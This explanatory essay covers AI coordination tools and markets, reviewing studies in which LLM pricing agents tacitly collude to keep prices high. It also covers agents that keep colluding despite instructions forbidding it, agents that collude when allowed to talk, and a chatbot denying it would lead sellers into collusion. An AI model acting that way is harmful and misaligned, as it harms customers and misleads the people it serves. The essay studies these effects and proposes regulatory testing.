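Four bakers who agree to raise the price of bread are cooperating at their customers' expense. Even a tool that a whole group uses openly for a common purpose can harm people outside the group. Optimists such as Krier expect easier coordination to help scattered members of the public most, because they are the worst organised today. Critics expect small groups with a lot at stake to gain first.

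### Four bakers and ten thousand customers

Suppose four bakers serve 10,000 customers, who each buy 100 loaves a year, and the bakers add 20p to every loaf. Each customer loses £20 a year and each baker gains £50,000. If opposing the increase takes £30 worth of effort per customer, nobody does it. If an AI tool cuts that to 50p, the customers can recover £200,000 for £5,000 worth of effort.

Customers still face Olson's free-rider problem, since anyone who sits out a boycott gets the lower price if it works. A buying club avoids this by limiting the discount to members. Suppose the agents of 6,000 customers offer to buy all their bread from one baker at 10p above the old price. That baker would make an extra £60,000 a year, compared with £50,000 from keeping to the price agreement with the other three bakers. Each member would save £10 a year, and the agreement would collapse, provided one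 baker has enough ovens to supply the whole club.

The optimists' prediction therefore holds only if the trouble of organising was the main obstacle for publics, members lose something by staying out, and the public has something to withhold, such as its spending, votes or labour. The critics' prediction depends on small groups getting useful tools sooner and turning that head start into a lasting advantage, for instance by getting favourable rules into law before anyone else has organised.

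Forethought hopes that large groups will use the tools to avoid exploitation by a few, and notes that tyrants have long tried to limit people's ability to network. But it also says that small cliques with clear interests find it easier to recognise what they have in common. Businesses have commercial reasons to buy the tools early, while negotiating on behalf of a whole society may take a lot of expensive computing that nobody has a commercial reason to pay for. Forethought therefore thinks wealthy actors might benefit first by default.

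Easier communication should help large groups such as customers more than it helps cartels. Four bakers form only six pairs, so easier messaging barely helps them. They struggle to keep prices fixed because each gains by secretly undercutting the others, and no court will enforce a price-fixing contract. A secret AI auditor that checked every baker's sales, with deposits in escrow, would let them enforce the agreement themselves. The customers' club can already sign ordinary contracts and go to court, so easier secret enforcement should help cartels more.

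### How pricing software learns to keep prices high

Sellers may be able to keep prices high without an agreement. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Under ordinary competition, each charges 1.33 and earns 0.08 a round. If all four charge 2.05, as a monopolist would, each earns 0.20. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 that round, a gain of 0.14. If the others respond by dropping to the competitive price, the firm earns 0.12 less per round than it did before the cut until prices recover, so two rounds of retaliation more than cancel the gain.

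This is the same direct reciprocity that lets two people escape the prisoner's dilemma, but here it raises prices for customers. Software can learn it by trial and error. A simple method, Q-learning, keeps a score for each price it might charge in each situation, such as the round after a rival's price cut. It tries many prices, raises the scores of those that bring in more profit over time, and increasingly picks the highest-scoring one. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which independent Q-learning programs reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. Some researchers whom Lee cites doubt that this is real coordination, because programs that stop experimenting too early can also get stuck at high prices.

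Lee summarises a study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, which found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had only predicted demand better, a single adopter should have gained too. The pattern better fits weaker competition between the two programs, though stations chose when to adopt. Other work that Lee cites found that prices can rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology, so higher prices may not always require two matching programs.

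### Language models as sellers

Shops have made limited use of Q-learning because it needs long, expensive training and rivals can exploit the trained algorithm. Language models come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in charge of rival firms for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from earlier rounds. The researchers told the agents to pursue long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, and the agents could not send messages.

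With two firms, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. Agents told that a lower price usually sells more charged 1.69 on average. Agents told to avoid anything that would undermine profit charged more, and their profits came close to a monopolist's. When Fish and colleagues gave the second set of instructions to GPT-5.2 in February 2026, it charged 1.79 on average, so the problem remained after two years of progress.

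The agents' notes suggest that fear of a price war kept prices up. To test this, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by 0.04 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The notes therefore affected prices, although each effect was small.

Fish and colleagues told some agents that profit now was better than profit later. An impatient seller should worry less about retaliation, but the average price stayed at 1.69 and the agents wrote about price wars more often. A seller who asked ChatGPT directly whether it would lead them into collusion would have learned little, because it replied that it would not.

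Lee tested what happens when sellers use different models. Each market had four sellers running the cheapest model from one or more of four companies, with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. In the table, 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits.

| Sellers | Share of the possible extra profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
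| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers made little money because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, which left customers worse off than a well-run cartel would have. The market with one seller of each kind gave customers 94% of the gain from moving from monopoly to competitive prices. But mixing models does not reliably protect customers, since Gemini and Claude together came closest to monopoly profits. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest price of the four, and both models largely stopped responding to rivals after about 30 rounds, so prices stayed where they were. The comparisons between particular mixes are uncertain because each was run only 20 times, and the ranking of models will soon be out of date.

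Sellers who don't use the most collusive model may still profit from it. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged 1.79 on average and Gemini 1.85. This small difference gave each DeepSeek seller 87% of the possible extra profit, compared with 59% for each Gemini seller. Lee points out that the firm that raised prices gained less than the one that followed, so a regulator would find a different firm depending on whether it looked for the one that raised prices or the one that gained most.

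### What competition law can reach

Under American and European law, collusion is illegal only if it involves some form of agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a contract. A firm that watches its rivals' prices and decides independently how to respond generally breaks neither rule. Four shops that each buy a pricing agent in good faith could therefore end up charging monopoly prices without doing anything illegal.

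The law restricts rivals more when they share software or data. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, for letting landlords pool confidential information. RealPage agreed in November 2025 to a settlement that limits its use of such data. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids coercing a business into accepting prices recommended by software that its competitors use. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a pricing algorithm, like an employee, as under the control of the firm that uses it, so a firm can't escape liability for an illegal agreement by blaming its software.

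American officials have become stricter about how well firms must understand their pricing tools. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, who said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." His warning doesn't make high prices illegal where firms haven't agreed on them.

Ordering agents to obey the law may not stop them from colluding. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and others in which instructions forbidding collusion did not reduce it, but an outside system of enforcement did. Letting agents talk to each other could make collusion worse. Fish and colleagues cite a test by Andon Labs in which models that could contact each other used that contact to collude.

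### When a stronger agent bargains with a weaker one

Customers can also lose because the other side has a better agent. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines agentic inequality by who has access to agents, how good the agents are and how many each person has. The best test of agent quality so far is *Project Deal* (2026), in which Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell employees' belongings.

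Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy or sell, and each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later exchanged the goods. Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for research, in which no goods changed hands. In two of these, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest.

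| Outcome | Difference when Opus replaced Haiku |
|---|---|
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Deals completed per person | 2 more |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher, which could be chance |
| Fairness of a deal, from 1 to 7, with 4 as fair to both | Practically none (4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku) |

The price should be about $5.13 higher when Opus sells to Haiku than when Haiku sells to Opus, which is roughly a quarter of the average price of about $20. In the most striking case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

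Hardly anyone noticed the disadvantage of having a weaker model. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. They had seen the results of all four markets, so someone who sees only one result has even less to go on. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to prices, which suggests that users can't make up for a weak model with tough instructions, though Anthropic notes that another study did find an effect of instructions.

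The test probably understates some dangers, because the participants were colleagues trading among themselves, not customers dealing with a company that profits from their mistakes. It may overstate how much of the price gap came from bargaining, since Opus may also have been better at picking out promising trades.

Weak agents can also lose money without any haggling. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI assistants ordered meals for 100 customers from 300 restaurants. Each assistant had to find a restaurant that offered the right dishes and amenities, such as live music, at the lowest price. Giving the assistants 100 search results instead of three left their customers 4% worse off with GPT-4o, 44% worse off with GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting and 65% worse off with Claude Sonnet 4.

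One reason may be that all the models tended to accept the first offer they received. According to Bansal and colleagues, this made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a restaurant as a better offer. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose more carefully. As long as agents have this habit, businesses can profit from it without colluding. *Institutional AI* describes research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited shopping agents' biases and together harmed consumers. For example, a platform might learn to charge restaurants for faster connections while the restaurants learn to answer first and charge more.

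### Would a public agent close the gap?

Krier's answer to unequal agents is for governments or charities to fund basic ones. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists this among several remedies and says that any solution is unlikely to come easily.

Project Deal gives a rough idea of how much money people lose by having a weaker agent. People in the main market took part in about five deals each. At a loss of around $2.50 a deal, someone with Haiku would have lost about $14 to people with Opus, out of a budget of $100, and missed a couple of deals. A public agent as good as Haiku would not reduce that loss, but one as good as Opus would remove it, because the advantages of two equally strong agents nearly cancel out. Anthropic estimates that prices would be only $0.23 higher with Opus on both sides than with Haiku on both sides.

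So a public agent has to keep up with the agents it negotiates against, and those will keep improving. Anyone who can buy a better agent for less than $2.50 a deal has a reason to do so, and the government would then have to upgrade everyone else's again, as in the bidding contest between the ten suppliers. The gain from having the better agent would probably be much larger for an apartment or a car.

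The case for providing a free agent is stronger for people who would otherwise have none, but Project Deal can't show how much they would gain, because every participant had an agent. Giving each person one free agent also doesn't address differences in how many agents people have. A landlord with hundreds of agents can negotiate with every applicant in a city at once, while each applicant's one agent may not know what the others have offered.

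When Bansal and colleagues gave each assistant the three best-matching restaurants, two small models that anyone can download came close to the leading commercial ones, but they fell well behind when they had to search for themselves. In such markets, public money might do more good if spent on an honest directory than on a stronger model for everyone. A directory would help less with buying a used car, because the buyer must still haggle.

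Because people don't notice when their agent does badly, a public body could also test agents and publish the results. It could have different agents sell the same items to the same buyers, as Anthropic did. Testing would cost far less than providing millions of agents, but suppliers might tune their agents to the test.

Another proposal is to restrict agents to dealing with others of similar ability. This would protect weak agents from strong ones, but it would also split the market. A tenant with a cheap agent might never see flats whose landlords use expensive agents.

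Pooling avoids some of these problems. If 200 tenants negotiate rents together, they can pay £2 each to share one excellent £400 agent. Their landlord would then face a single opponent with as much information as its own agents have. The tenants would still have to agree on what to ask for. A public fund for agents that represent groups might help scattered people more than spending the same money on individual agents. The fund would need to be independent of the government, because people will often be bargaining with the government over taxes, benefits or planning permission.

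### Agents that favour their own group

Agents that represent a group may treat outsiders worse even when nobody asks them to. In the sharing game described earlier, Chen had each agent divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other group, and measured favouritism as the first share minus the second.

| What Chen changed | Effect on favouritism |
|---|---|
| Let agents keep points instead of giving them away | The effect of the label alone fell from about 6 points to about 2 |
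| Added ten rounds of shared history | Rose by about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of 15 OpenAI models |
| Replaced the history with one of equal sharing | Fell to between 0 and 1.6 points |
| Replaced it with one in which the agent's own group favoured the other | Reversed on all 15 models |
| Made the outsider generous and the insider stingy towards the agent | Reversed on 11 of 15 models |
| Showed how wealthy each agent was | Fell from 6.7 to 4.0 points on GPT-4.1 mini |

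The last five rows come from tests in which agents could keep points for themselves. In earlier experiments, giving required no sacrifice, and Chen argues that this exaggerated the effect of a group label alone. When giving meant keeping fewer points, favouritism came mostly from agents copying what they had seen their group do.

That makes first impressions important. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 shared equally from the first round, so there was no favouritism for them to copy. When Chen gave them an invented history in which groups favoured their own members, both models favoured their own label by more than 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most resistant to this effect, copying generosity towards the other group but showing less than 1 point of favouritism towards its own.

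Repairing trust within a group can increase the bias against outsiders. Chen had two members of an agent's own group turn on it, which made most agents far less loyal. Fifteen rounds later, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism towards its group was 2.3 points if nobody did anything, 6.1 if the offenders apologised, 6.9 if they returned the points they had taken, and 9.3 if the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. A reprimand is a sensible way to keep order within a group, but it also brought back the preference for insiders.

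The labels in the experiment were meaningless and the agents represented nobody. Real delegates might see labels that matter, such as the name of a trade association. If the association's members had a history of giving each other better terms, their agents might extend the same terms to a new member and refuse them to an outsider. Showing each firm's own record would help the stronger models judge that firm fairly. The size of the effect also depends on wording, and on some smaller models, rewriting the instructions in plain prose made the effect of history disappear.

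### Rules that favour wide coordination

The most direct way to stop a few groups from gaining first is to give everyone the same tools, including software that finds loopholes in laws and company charters. But open access also gives them to criminals and price-fixers, and large groups are expensive to serve. If a private interview with an AI facilitator costs 20p, consulting four bakers costs 80p, while consulting 10,000 customers costs £2,000. Forethought suggests that governments and charities pay for uses that the market would neglect, such as agreements between whole societies.

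If groups had to publish the terms of their agreements, outsiders could see when a deal harms them. Tenants could find out, for instance, that their landlords had all accepted the same formula for setting rent. But openness can also help sellers keep prices high. The agents in the experiments by Lee and by Fish and colleagues saw every rival's price after every round, so they could notice an undercut immediately. Publishing prices late would slow retaliation but also make it harder for customers to find the best offer. It may be better to require prompt publication of joint agreements while keeping individual sellers' discounts private, so that a baker can offer the customers' club a deal without the other three bakers finding out immediately.

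People also need to be able to take their own agents from one platform to another so they can compare offers and leave. But they have to set up and pay for these agents, which may work less well than a platform's own. Shahidi and colleagues add that platforms learn less about customers who bring their own agents, which gives platforms a reason to slow those agents down.

Agents also create traffic that someone has to pay for. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, has introduced a way for sites to charge AI agents that visit them. At 1p a page, an agent that checked 300 restaurants would spend £3 to find one meal, which would again favour users with more money. Another drawback is that common technical standards would make it easier for sellers' agents to contact one another as well as their customers.

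Limits on secret agreements would hurt cartels most, because they have to hide their agreements from customers and regulators. But workers organising a union, or citizens organising against a corrupt government, may need secrecy too. Forethought describes the same problem in software that matches people with shared aims. If too many people can see what users want, companies and states can use the software for surveillance, but if nobody can, criminals can use it to find partners.

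A compromise would be to protect the names of a group's members but not the deals it makes. A union could then keep its membership list private and publish its demands. Competing firms would have to give a regulator a copy of any agreement their agents make, even if they had good reasons to hide it from the public, as two AI developers might when they check each other's compliance with a safety pact. The regulator would need enough staff to read the agreements and enough independence not to leak them or use them against critics.

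Disclosure would not stop sellers whose agents arrive at high prices independently, because there would be no agreement to disclose. A regulator could instead test pricing agents before firms use them, in simulated markets with different mixtures of rivals, and refuse to approve agents that keep prices high. The tests would have to be frequent, because suppliers release new models every few months and changing one sentence in an agent's instructions can change the price it sets. Testing would also delay good products, and small shops might find it harder to pay for approval than large chains.
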